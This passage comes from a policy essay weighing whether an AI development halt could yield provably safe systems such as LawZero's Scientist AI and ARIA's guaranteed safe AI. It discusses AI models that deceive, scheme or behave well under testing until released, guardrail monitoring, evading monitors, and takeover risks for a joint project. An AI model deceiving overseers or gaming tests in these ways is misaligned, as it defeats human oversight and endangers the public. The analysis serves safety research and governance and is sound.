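LawZero plans two kinds of prototype. One is a set of small models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters, that it would train from scratch by the new method. It would compare each with an ordinary open model of the same size trained on the same data, which would isolate the effect of the training method. But models this small could not compete with the leading ones.

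The other prototype would start from a large existing model, preferably one that had been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning. LawZero would then fine-tune this model, which means continuing its training, with the new objective and the new form of data. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch, and the result would be much more capable than the small models, but it would lose the mathematical guarantee.

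The safety theorem's upper bound on the chance of a dangerous Predictor is C_bad × R_shell, where R_shell describes how common dangerous Predictors are before training begins. The argument that R_shell is tiny depends on training starting from random networks. But a pretrained model has already learned to imitate people, including people who lie to protect themselves. If 20% of the pretrained models in some loss band had picked up a dangerous tendency, the theorem could never give a bound below 20%, even if fine-tuning added no danger.

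Bengio thinks a fine-tuned model would probably be safe anyway, depending on how much fine-tuning it received. He hopes to support this with measurements showing that deception falls as fine-tuning continues, while the model's abilities stay the same.

LawZero has already found that the second part is hard to measure. Most of the open models it tried scored worse on standard tests after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had trained them too closely on those tests. Suppose a model's score falls from 80 to 72 after training with the Scientist AI objective. If the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning would have lowered it to 73, the new objective may account for only one point of the drop. LawZero will need comparisons like this, or new test questions, before it can tell companies that training for honesty doesn't make a model less capable.

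Good results from the small models would still be weak evidence that a large one is safe. A small model may show no sign of scheming because it isn't capable of it. Amodei made the same objection to studying alignment in 2023. The small prototypes are therefore a better test of whether the training works than of whether the finished system would be safe.

### Paying for a full-size system

LawZero raised US$30 million for its launch in June 2025 and had passed US$35 million after a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of millions would be enough for a proof of concept, but that training a full-size model from scratch would take billions.

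Governments have since committed most of the smaller sum. In February, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the federal government had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which wanted to expand to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, or a little over US$200 million (LawZero, 2026). The money will help pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

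This fits Bengio's estimate for a proof of concept, but it will not pay for a full-size model. If LawZero had 200 employees who each cost C$250,000 a year, it would spend C$50 million a year on staff, and the whole commitment would last six years with nothing spent on computing.

LawZero now plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. These will probably be guardrails based on fine-tuned models, since Bengio has put the guardrail first and fine-tuning is the cheaper way to make a capable one. That date seems realistic, but such a guardrail would not come with the guarantee.

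### From a demonstration to a guarantee

Bengio says a guardrail can be smaller than the agent it monitors because it specialises in predicting harm. The agentic version would need about as much computing as the leading models, more than LawZero could afford. A company, a government or a group of donors would have to take over, and they are unlikely to do so until the prototypes work.

These steps have to happen in order, so a delay in one delays those after it. If LawZero gives a convincing demonstration in 2027, finds a funder within a year, and then needs two or three years to prepare the data and train increasingly large models, a full-size Scientist AI might exist in 2030 or 2031. This rough guess assumes that nothing goes badly wrong.

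Wiblin likened a first Scientist AI to OpenAI's GPT-1, a 2018 model that worked poorly but persuaded people that the approach was worth pursuing. OpenAI needed nearly five more years to reach GPT-4. LawZero could move faster because other developers have already worked out how to train very large networks. But it would also need a mathematical argument that its system was safe, which OpenAI did not need to release GPT-4.

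Preparing the data should not take long if existing models can do most of it. Wiblin suggested that these models could record who said what, when and where, and collect a cautious set of verified facts. Bengio said this was the plan. If a model could convert a million words for $1, converting 10 trillion words would cost $10 million, which is small compared with the cost of a full-size training run. Accuracy is a bigger concern, because Bengio and colleagues have not published a finished algorithm for the conversion.

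The guarantee itself could take much longer, because it depends on solving open research problems as well as on engineering. One problem is how to build a consequence-invariant training process. Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the training penalty in two, with one part for explaining past records and one for predicting the future. The network's explanations would affect its forecasts, but errors in the forecasts could not change the explanations. A Predictor would then have no way to adopt a false explanation for the sake of its possible effects. This seems sensible, but they have not yet analysed whether it satisfies their formal definition.

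A government would also want evidence that C_bad and R_shell are small, and nobody can calculate either. LawZero says the assumptions behind its proposal would benefit from empirical stress-testing. Someone may well spend billions on a full-size Scientist AI that works well but has no guarantee a government could check. More computing would not necessarily fix this, and there is no good basis for estimating how long the missing research would take.

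### How ARIA's plans changed

Plans in this field can go out of date quickly, as the history of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, running since mid-2024, illustrates. Under Dalrymple's original thesis, the programme was to demonstrate AI doing valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Ammann recounts that this was meant to help persuade people that developers should release powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

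The programme had three parts. Some teams would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Another team would develop AI that was good at using those tools. The rest would apply the results to problems such as balancing energy networks and designing clinical trials.

For the machine-learning part, ARIA intended to give £18 million to one non-profit with strong governance and security. It offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals, according to ARIA's programme page. It cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before the deadline.

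Dalrymple explained why in an interview with ARIA. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that ordinary models would soon have many of the skills the programme needed. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable, and he thought ARIA would probably have selected nobody. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked whether they could stop. The chief executive agreed, and the £18 million went to the tools instead.

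ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects applying its work to physical systems such as power grids. These projects were meant to show a much safer way to release AI than giving the public a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA had assumed that companies might not make the riskiest models openly available, but says rapid progress proved this wrong. It let the first-round projects finish but made cybersecurity its main application.

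By May 2026, Ammann had taken over as director and Dalrymple had become technical adviser. Ammann's new thesis puts less weight on international agreement about gatekeepers, which has become less likely to come in time, and more on making society resilient to AI. In less than two years, the programme's leaders had found that AI was improving faster than they expected.

A halt would change the politics, because countries that had agreed to stop training powerful models might also agree on rules for restarting. But ARIA can't be counted on to finish a gatekeeper for general-purpose AI by the end of 2027. Ammann expects the programme to produce tools and some convincing demonstrations, and thinks other people will build the most important applications after it ends.

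Those demonstrations will mostly be secure software. ARIA is inviting teams to use AI to build important components with machine-checked proofs of their security. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group of hackers will attack each finished system. An earlier call closed in July, but ARIA has not yet announced which teams it chose, so there is little evidence so far of how quickly AI can verify complete systems that people use.

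### Why AI speeds up proofs more than models

Ammann's thesis cites a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics program on its own. The test's designers estimated that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to do the same. The seL4 team needed 11 person-years to prove 7,500 lines correct by hand, and at that rate the new program would take about 23 person-years. The comparison is loose because seL4 is an operating-system kernel, but it gives some idea of how far verification has fallen behind programming.

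AI is helping to close this gap. By 2025, AI systems could write formal proofs for olympiad problems, and in 2026 they wrote computer-checked proofs of research-level theorems. Progress has been fast partly because a proof checker reliably accepts or rejects each attempt automatically, so a developer can score millions of attempts without a mathematician reading any of them. Dalrymple also points out that a checker is harder to cheat than a set of software tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

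Software for storing and checking proofs may also need to change, because its designers had human users in mind. One aim of Ammann's programme is a shared database in which many AI agents can try different routes to a proof at once. The database would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, and adding a theorem would not require rechecking all the old ones. For physical systems controlled by neural networks, a developer could train a second network to serve as the certificate, as the four risk scores do in the battery example.

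World models and specifications have no equivalent of the proof checker. A checker can't detect that a grid model leaves out a kind of storm that happens, or that the voltage limits are wrong. Ammann writes that as verification grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to audit carefully.

This limits how much time faster proofs can save. Suppose a guarantee for a grid controller takes 15 person-years, with 10 for the proofs, 3 for the world model and 2 for the specification. If AI makes the proofs 100 times faster, the total falls to 5.1 person-years, so the whole job gets only about three times faster. Making the proofs another 100 times faster would save only about five more person-weeks.

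AI can also draft models and specifications. Ammann wants tools that point out hidden assumptions, look for unusual cases and help people put their aims into words. These should save a lot of time, but people would still have to review the drafts. If a world model had 10,000 equations and an engineer could check 20 a day, one engineer would need 500 working days to review it. Money can speed up this kind of work by paying for more engineers, and ten of them would finish in about ten weeks.

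Money is less useful when researchers have to wait for evidence. If engineers put 30 similar world models into use each year, and any errors showed up within a year, they would need ten years to build the record of 300 sound models that supports an error rate below about 1%. It would take longer for errors that show up only as equipment ages or the climate changes.

Some of the knowledge is also in people's heads. While developing mathematical models of how medicines reach patients, one of ARIA's teams, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. For scientific models in fields such as epidemiology and economics, Ammann suggests that researchers may have to check that a model is consistent rather than correct. That would catch some mistakes, but a consistent model can still be wrong about how many people will fall ill.

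Specifications also raise political questions, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whose preferences count. How to combine conflicting preferences fairly is still an open problem in Ammann's programme. A few engineers could settle these questions in an afternoon for a battery's temperature limit, but settling them for an AI that advises governments might take years, however good the software was.

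The Scientist AI would avoid much of this work, because it would learn its own model of the world and use a description of harm written in ordinary language. This is a good reason to expect a working Scientist AI before a general-purpose guaranteed safe AI. But people could not inspect the Scientist AI's model equation by equation, so they would have to rely more on assumptions about how it was trained.

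### Getting people to use the results

Verified software has spread slowly. The seL4 team finished its main proof in 2009, and DARPA had shown by the mid-2010s that such software could protect a helicopter from hackers. In 2026, ARIA was still paying for work to find out whether the approach was practical at scale. The effort of writing proofs by hand probably explains much of this delay, so making proofs easier to produce may help a lot.

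They will not remove every cause. Ammann notes that a proof's value depends entirely on who is willing to act on it. A regulator would need to know that a company's proof applied to the software it was running, not to an earlier or safer version. The company might want to keep its design secret. Cryptographers have methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, but someone would have to adapt these methods to proofs of this size. Governments that did not trust each other would face the same problem.

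The Scientist AI's guardrail could spread faster, because a company could add it to an existing model without retraining anything, perhaps within months of a good demonstration. Persuading companies to replace their models would be much harder. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the leading developers have enough money to try his method but are too absorbed in competing with one another to focus on it. Wiblin suggested that a company falling behind might take the risk. Bengio found this plausible, but he would prefer a coalition of governments to fund the most advanced systems.

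A halt could make this step easier. Developers who were not rushing to release their next model would have spare staff and computers, and a different kind of system might be their only legal way to build a more capable product. A halt could also slow the research, since much of the recent progress in writing proofs has come from the frontier development it would stop.

### What a halt of five or twenty years might produce

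Within five years, researchers could probably verify a good deal of important software, including some needed to enforce a halt. They might also certify controllers for a few well-understood machines. LawZero or its successors could bring improved guardrails into wide use and, with enough money, build a full-size Scientist AI. A government that ended the halt then would most likely be relying on tests of the Scientist AI, not on a guarantee that the government could check.

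Twenty years would allow time for the slower work. Engineers could build a track record for their world models and learn which kinds of error recur. Researchers could train many generations of Predictors and see whether dangerous ones appear. Even so, the theoretical problems might remain unsolved, and a long run of harmless Predictors might not rule out a rare dangerous one.

Premise 4 therefore looks plausible for verified software and narrow controllers, and for a Scientist AI without its full guarantee. Neither agenda has a date for a provably safe superintelligence that governments could plan around. If they decided to end a halt only once such a system existed, they would have to be prepared for the halt to last indefinitely.

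## What a halt would have to permit, and what would end it

A halt could stop researchers from building the system it was supposed to give them time to build. A Scientist AI with its full guarantee has to be trained from scratch at close to the scale of the leading models. People who write proofs for guaranteed safe AI increasingly rely on strong general-purpose models. Governments would have to decide which of this work to permit and what evidence would be enough to end the halt.

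### Limits on computing

Training a neural network takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for every fragment of text it reads. This rule of thumb roughly shows how MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 would affect the two designs. The sizes below are guesses. The last two rows draw on a disclosure by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far fewer.

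| Training run | Operations | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for one kind of machine (1 million parameters, 10 billion examples) | 6 × 10¹⁶ | Legal, no report needed |
| Small Scientist AI (10 billion parameters, 1 trillion fragments) | 6 × 10²² | Legal, with inspectors |
| Guardrail fine-tuned from an existing model (100 billion parameters, 100 billion fragments) | 6 × 10²² | Legal |
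| Full-size Scientist AI | Perhaps 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | Illegal |
| New general-purpose model that writes proofs | Perhaps 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | Illegal |

LawZero could therefore build both of its prototypes but not the finished system. The fine-tuned guardrail would be legal, but fine-tuning loses the mathematical guarantee. The treaty's technical body could adjust the cap, but raising it for everyone would also allow larger ordinary models, so a full-size Scientist AI would need its own exemption.

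A halt would hinder work on guaranteed safe AI less, because a controller for a battery or a power grid can be tiny. If the halt let people keep using existing models, researchers could also continue to write proofs with them, though without the improvements that new models would have brought.

A cap on computing would probably also restrict predictors more than agents. The research group Epoch AI notes that training methods differ in how much capability they add per operation, and thinks that training models to reason, often by reinforcement learning, probably adds more at the margin. A developer near the cap could switch to reinforcement learning, but LawZero's design rules out rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The advantage for agents may not last, since the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes reinforcement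 learning as a very inefficient way to train large models. But reinforcement learning is also harder to police. Regulators can track pretraining through its computing and energy use, and Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that newer methods are less visible.

### Limits on research

MIRI's draft also restricts research into methods that would sharply cut the computing a general-purpose model needs. Bengio might be working on such a method. He told 80,000 Hours that he expects a Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model trained with the same data and computing. It would have to reason in a structured way and would learn causes, which stay the same when circumstances change. If his method needed only a third of the usual computing, a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ operations would fit within the cap of 10²⁴. Somebody else could use the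 method to build a stronger model and then add reinforcement learning, so inspectors would have reason to worry about the research even if they trusted LawZero.

A ban on AI that does AI research could cause a more immediate problem, because LawZero plans to have existing models convert its training data into records of claims and facts. A strict ban would cover this work, and people could not convert trillions of words by hand. The work also carries a safety risk, since an untrustworthy model could insert false statements into the data as facts. The safety argument of Bengio and colleagues requires that nobody has selected the observations with hostile intent. Bengio's plan reduces the danger by having engineers decide which whole databases count as factual, so that no model judges individual statements. A sensible ban would probably permit such clerical work if people could check samples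 of it.

Governments could also ban a training method. Bengio once showed a meeting of reinforcement learning researchers a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil". A ban on reinforcement learning would not restrict the Scientist AI and would remove its main competitor. But it would damage guaranteed safe AI, because Dalrymple's workflow uses reinforcement learning to train controllers, and a proof checker's verdicts are an excellent source of rewards for models that write proofs.

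An exemption for small controllers would be easy to write, but one for proof-writing models would be much harder, since a model that can find long proofs can probably also find security flaws. Operators could keep such a model at a sealed site and let out only proof certificates. If nobody needed to read the proof, they could let out only the checker's yes-or-no result.

### Limits on predictive ability

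In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported the proposal). Perplexity comes from the average penalty in pretraining, which researchers call the loss. With natural logarithms, it is

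perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better, so a limit would set a level that no model may go below.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls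 the proposal a fancy way of having no limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

That criticism is fair about the details but too dismissive of the principle. Under the current proposal, companies would pace themselves, which is far short of a halt. But a treaty could use the same measure, so its side effects matter.

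Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, while o3 scores 149. A loss limit set between the two would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

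Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. If the limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

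This is a serious defect for a halt. The Scientist AI is in the same position as GPT-4.5, because nearly all its ability is supposed to come from predicting past data. A limit on predictive ability would stop it at the threshold, while a company that made agents could reach the same threshold and keep improving its systems by other means. A company that sells chatbots could also cheat by letting its text prediction get worse, but this would not help LawZero much, because prediction is what it would be selling.

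How strict the limit would be in practice depends on how inspectors measured it. The Predictor gives probabilities that statements are true, so inspectors would have to convert these into probabilities for fragments of text. Its training data also records who wrote each passage and when, which makes the passage easier to predict, so they would need to test every model in the same way on the same text. They would also have to choose whether to test the Predictor's immediate answers or those it gives after the Explainer has proposed reasons. If they tested only immediate answers, better reasoning could raise the system's ability without affecting its score, much as reinforcement learning does for ordinary models.

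Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would suit a halt better. An honest predictor might well be less able than an agent to evade monitoring, and governments could count that in its favour. Until they do, limits on pretraining alone will tend to fall on the wrong system. Even Anthropic's latest voluntary step applies to pretraining. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, some of them from reinforcement learning, to projects that include alignment.

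### An exemption for a joint project

If the halt prohibits full-size training runs, someone will need permission to do one. A common suggestion is to allow one closely supervised international project while everyone else stays under the cap. Bengio has a related idea, a coalition of governments that would fund the most advanced AI and control it together. Companies could do much of the work, but governments would make the decisions. Members would sign the treaty he described to Wiblin, promising to develop advanced AI safely, to share its benefits, and not to use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily.

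Bengio would want ways to verify compliance, so that even governments that distrusted one another could prefer the treaty to no treaty. He would start with democracies and hopes the whole world would eventually join. He argues that if ten governments were in charge, one bad member could not take over.

Bengio designed this for a world still racing to build AI, and it does not fit a halt well. He hopes that countries such as Canada and the European states could overtake the leading companies with a safer method, then use it as leverage in negotiations with the great powers. During a halt, the United States and China would have promised to stop training large models, and they would be unlikely to keep that promise while a group that excluded them trained one. An exempt project would therefore need both as members from the beginning, which means including at least one government that is not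 a democracy.

Wiblin also objected that ten or twenty governments could join together to oppress the rest of the world, or that one of them could seize control later. Their leaders might also use the AI against their own citizens, and governments, unlike companies, have armies. Bengio replied that the members' commitments would have to be clear, and admitted that his plan was not guaranteed to work. A single project would also remove commercial competition, which helps prevent a concentration of power, according to Altman and Brockman's essay.

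Technical controls could help a little. For example, the project could encrypt the trained network and divide the key among ten governments so that any seven could unlock it. Six governments could not take the system, but four could prevent anyone from using it. Requiring nine would make a takeover harder but let any two members block the project. No threshold protects against both dangers, and none helps if enough members collude.

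The exempted work could also set off a race. Scientists from each country would learn how to train the system and could secretly repeat the work in their home countries. A stolen copy of the Predictor would be even more valuable, because a short program could turn it into an agent. The project's managers might hurry too, since each member government could fear that the halt would collapse before the work was finished.

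Some of the rules proposed for companies could also apply to the joint project. Amodei's principles for American legislation include evaluators who work inside a company with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (both discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Each member could send such evaluators to the joint project. They would be much harder to deceive than visiting inspectors, but they would also learn the methods the other members most want to keep from spreading.

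Despite these problems, a joint project looks better than exempting several national ones, which would still race each other. Governments could also narrow the exemption. If the project were allowed to build a predictor but not an agent, and had to keep the predictor on secure servers, a takeover would be less rewarding and easier to notice.

### Three conditions for ending a halt

A release condition is the test a system must pass before governments lift a halt, either entirely or for one kind of system. The simplest test is a proof that the system is safe. Taken literally, no general-purpose system could pass it, because nobody can prove that a model of the whole world is right. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he is promising a vanishingly small probability of harm, not a 100% guarantee, so even a Scientist AI that worked as planned would fail the test.

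The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, instead calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. Bengio, who signed the statement, described a similar standard in the interview. He wanted developers to show, in a way that independent scientists would accept, that a system is safe.

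A scientific consensus can reflect every kind of evidence, including doubts about a proof's assumptions. But the statement sets no level of risk, and scientists can agree for different reasons, as METR and Anthropic did about Anthropic's July models. A government might also pay scientists to disagree if it was behind in AI development, or to agree if it was ahead. A treaty would need to specify in advance who sits on the panel and how many members must be convinced.

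Public support is a separate matter from safety. A safe system could still put half a country out of work, and the people affected have a reasonable claim to be consulted. But support would be hard to measure in countries without free elections, and people could come to support a dangerous system because it had already made them richer.

A third kind of condition sets a maximum probability of harm. This works well when someone can calculate the probability, as with the battery controller. For a general-purpose system, experts would have to estimate it, and their estimates could easily differ by a factor of a thousand. A precise threshold would then make the decision look rigorous without settling it. Governments might do best to combine the conditions, setting a numerical limit wherever a certificate exists and having a panel judge everything the certificate assumes.

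### Who chooses the threshold

In Bengio and colleagues' theorem, developers take the permitted increase in risk, A_safe, as given. Bengio says the guardrail's threshold is for society to choose and may depend on the kind of harm. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone corresponds to 80 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance to 8,000. Somebody with a fatal illness that AI might cure could reasonably accept more risk than a healthy person with young children, and a state losing a war might accept more than either.

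The voting rule could matter as much as the number. If ten governments each had an independent 80% chance of accepting a safety case, a simple majority would approve it about 97% of the time, but all ten would approve it only about 11% of the time. Requiring unanimity protects cautious countries from risks that others impose on them. It also lets any one government keep the halt going for reasons unrelated to safety, for instance because it sells oil and fears that AI will make energy cheaper.

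### What rivals could check for themselves

A government will not lift a halt just because its rival says a system is safe. With guaranteed safe AI, the government could run its own proof checker on the certificate without knowing how the developers trained the controller. It would still have to study the world model and the specification, and the rival would have to reveal the controller or prove the same facts cryptographically.

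The Scientist AI is much harder to check from outside, because its safety case depends on the process that produced it. A finished network does not come with a reliable record of its training. A rival would need to have watched the training run, or to have detailed logs that it could check by repeating parts of the run.

Suppose the developers divide a run into 1,000 stages and secretly use a prohibited reward in ten of them. If a rival repeats 100 stages at random, it has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten, and repeating 300 raises this to about 97%. But if the whole run took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, repeating even 100 stages would take 5 × 10²⁴, or five times the limit in MIRI's draft, so the exemption would have to cover the checking as well as the training.

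The rival would also have to inspect the data, because a member of a joint project could contribute false measurements labelled as facts, and the Predictor would then give honest answers based on them. The rival would need to confirm that the network in use is the one it inspected, which is fairly easy with a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. Any further training would change the fingerprint and should require a new review.

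Even if the developers followed the design exactly, a proof about the design could not certify any particular Predictor, so governments would also need tests of the trained network. Because those tests can only be run after training, governments would have to permit training before they had all the evidence for release. A treaty should therefore set separate conditions for training a system and for using it.

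### Whether a demand for proof makes a halt permanent

Some critics of a long pause think it would never end. They doubt that developers could prove a new general-purpose system safe even after decades, because nobody has a method for doing so in the strict sense and a system that concealed its intentions might pass any examination. Lifting the halt would also become more frightening with time, because better chips and methods would accumulate and developers might make several years' progress almost at once when the limits disappeared. Governments that foresaw this could keep extending the halt. Enforcement would also become more intrusive as training a powerful model became cheaper.

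A temporary halt can become permanent, or it can end with rules that let most of the work resume. Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, then decided to phase out nuclear power, and closed its last reactors in 2023. But biologists who paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 resumed most of them within about two years. The American guidelines of 1976 sorted experiments by risk, required stricter containment for the more dangerous ones and prohibited a few. Officials relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated.

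A halt on AI could end in a similar way, with a different condition for each use:

1. Verified software and controllers for well-understood machines need only a valid certificate and a review of its assumptions. Most halts would never cover them.
2. A predictor could work as a guardrail on secure servers once it had caught more dangerous actions than existing monitors in independent tests.
3. Scientists and doctors could then put questions to it through a scaffold that limited the subject and kept records.
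4. Agents could follow in one field at a time, after tests of the complete agent.
5. Superintelligence would come last, if at all, under the strictest condition.

Governments could raise the cap on computing in the same gradual way. If they allowed a tenfold increase every two years, moving from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations would take four years. This would largely avoid the sudden jump and leave time to study each generation.

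The plan works best for narrow systems, because a certificate covers one use and provides little assurance about others. A general-purpose Predictor that answers medical questions can also answer questions about weapons, and only the scaffold and the guardrail stop it from doing so. The early steps therefore have to be reversible. Once thousands of people have copied a file, governments cannot recall it the way they can shut down a secure server. Because small risks add up, the treaty would also need to limit the total risk of the whole sequence, as well as the risk of each step.

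Biologists could also study dangerous organisms in a sealed laboratory, where an organism cannot recognise a test and behave well until it gets out. AI researchers may lack this advantage, because an AI system might be able to do that. Success with one generation of AI is weaker evidence about the next.

Stepwise release is therefore a good answer to the fear that a halt would keep useful AI from people indefinitely, but it does not guarantee that anyone will ever pass the last step. Some supporters of a halt would accept this, since a world without superintelligence could still have most of what the earlier steps allow. Others would consider a permanent ban an enormous loss, and they have good reason to ask for a release condition that somebody could realistically meet.

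## Whether the finished systems could compete

Even if a system met the release condition, states and companies would still have to find it useful enough to prefer it to breaking the agreement (premise 5). The safety tax is the extra cost of a safe AI compared with an equivalent one without the safeguards. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) point out in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that this tax can be close to zero, or even negative, where customers reject unsafe products, as most would reject a fast self-driving car that crashed.

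A safe system can cost more to run, do its work less well, take longer to develop, or do fewer kinds of work. The two designs differ on all four:

| Part of the tax | Proved controller | Scientist AI as a guardrail | Scientist AI as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | Very low | Moderate to high, since it checks every action | Unknown |
| Ability | Small loss with a precise world model, large loss with a cautious one | Blocks some useful actions | Untested |
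| Speed of development | Slow at first, faster for similar machines | Fairly fast, because it is an add-on | Probably slower than for ordinary agents |
| Range of tasks | Only those with a usable specification | Same as the agent it monitors | General, in principle |

How much less capable or more expensive a safe system could be and still attract users depends on what else they could use. In an open race, the alternative is the best ordinary AI anyone can build. During a halt, the alternatives are existing models and whatever violators can build in secret. After a halt, the alternatives depend on whether the rules that replace it still restrict ordinary AI.

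### What a guarantee costs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that guaranteed systems could plausibly remain competitive. Its main economic argument is that developers have to repeat thorough tests for every new system, but can reuse specifications and verification tools. The paper gives no figures, but suppose the specifications and tools cost $50 million to create, verifying each system costs another $1 million, and testing each system costs $5 million. Verification would then be cheaper overall from the thirteenth system onwards. The argument is strongest for large families of similar machines, because a developer who moves from batteries to aircraft has to pay for a new world model.

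Running costs should be low, since the proof checker finishes before the system starts. The loss of ability depends on how cautious the world model has to be. The battery controller described earlier rests the battery when it is Hot, which happens in only about 0.1% of hours. Running it at half power in those hours would add about 0.05% to its output, so the guarantee reduces output very little. If the engineers were less sure of their model and had to rest the battery when it was Warm as well, they would lose roughly 5% of its output.

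The limited range of tasks is a much bigger problem. The 2024 paper lists eight possible uses, and their specifications vary widely in quality. When an AI translates a program into another language, the original program defines the right answer. The rules for dividing up a data centre's computing power are also fairly easy to write, because they come from contracts and legal limits. For a self-driving car, the paper suggests a "rulebook" that ranks rules by importance, so that avoiding a pedestrian could take priority over staying in lane.

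Other entries mostly restate the problem. The household robot must ensure that no one is harmed, the medical adviser must make precise diagnoses and recommend effective treatments, and the climate system must stabilise the climate without damaging the ecosystem. These goals are reasonable, but a verifier could not use them as written. Replacing old software with verified code is somewhere in between, because the AI has to infer what the old program was meant to do and might preserve a bug.

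Most uses of general-purpose AI, including writing, advice and research, have no usable specification. Programming is only a partial exception, because customers often cannot say exactly what they want a new program to do. Without a specification there is no guaranteed product to buy, so the safety tax is effectively 100%. Guaranteed safe AI could compete well in software security and critical infrastructure, where operators already pay to meet strict safety standards, but it would not replace the general-purpose systems that a halt took away.

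### What the Scientist AI would cost

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested to Bengio that a full-size monitor would double the computing needed, because a company would have to train a Scientist AI as well as the agent it monitored. Bengio called this "roughly right", though a specialised guardrail would need less. Companies may already accept using extra computing for monitoring. Wiblin understood that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor itself, after trying less capable models. If so, replacing that monitor with a Scientist AI of the same size might add little to the running cost.

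The computing needed also depends on how often the guardrail runs and how much text it generates each time. Suppose it is a tenth of the agent's size and answers two questions about each action, one about the risk of acting and one about the risk of doing nothing. If each answer takes as much text as the agent's own step, the guardrail adds 20% to the computing. If it considers ten explanations before each answer, it adds 200%. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, agents whose actions a guardrail could block used 6.3 times as much text on office tasks. Those guardrails were ordinary language models, so LawZero's might do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that the overhead will be small.

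Bengio predicts that structured reasoning and a grasp of causes would make a Scientist AI more capable than an ordinary model. An ordinary model can write a chain of thought that sounds good but does not support its answer, whereas a Scientist AI would have to break its argument into parts that fit together, a bit like a proof. Learning causes could also help. For example, a model that has learned only that umbrella sales go with traffic jams will wrongly predict jams when a shop discounts umbrellas in dry weather, an error it would avoid if it had learned that rain causes both.

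Both reasons are plausible, but nobody has compared a trained Scientist AI with an ordinary model of the same size. Bengio and colleagues say that competitive performance depends on assumptions separate from those behind their safety theorem. Potash's results also suggest that the gain from structured reasoning could be small.

The Scientist AI may also lack practical skill. Wiblin recalled that models a year or two earlier knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page until developers gave them a lot of extra training. The Scientist AI should learn a good deal from records of other agents' actions, but it could not try something it was unsure about and learn from the result straight away. New results could go into the text it reads with a question, but consequence invariance would let it learn from them permanently only in a later training run.

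The Scientist AI would also depend on the ordinary agents it is meant to replace, because they would produce the best records of skilled computer use. During a halt, developers could use existing records but would get few new ones from stronger agents.

### The argument that tools lose to agents

Gwern argued in 2016 that Tool AIs, which only give people information, will lose to AIs that act. The argument has two premises, one about economics and one about intelligence.

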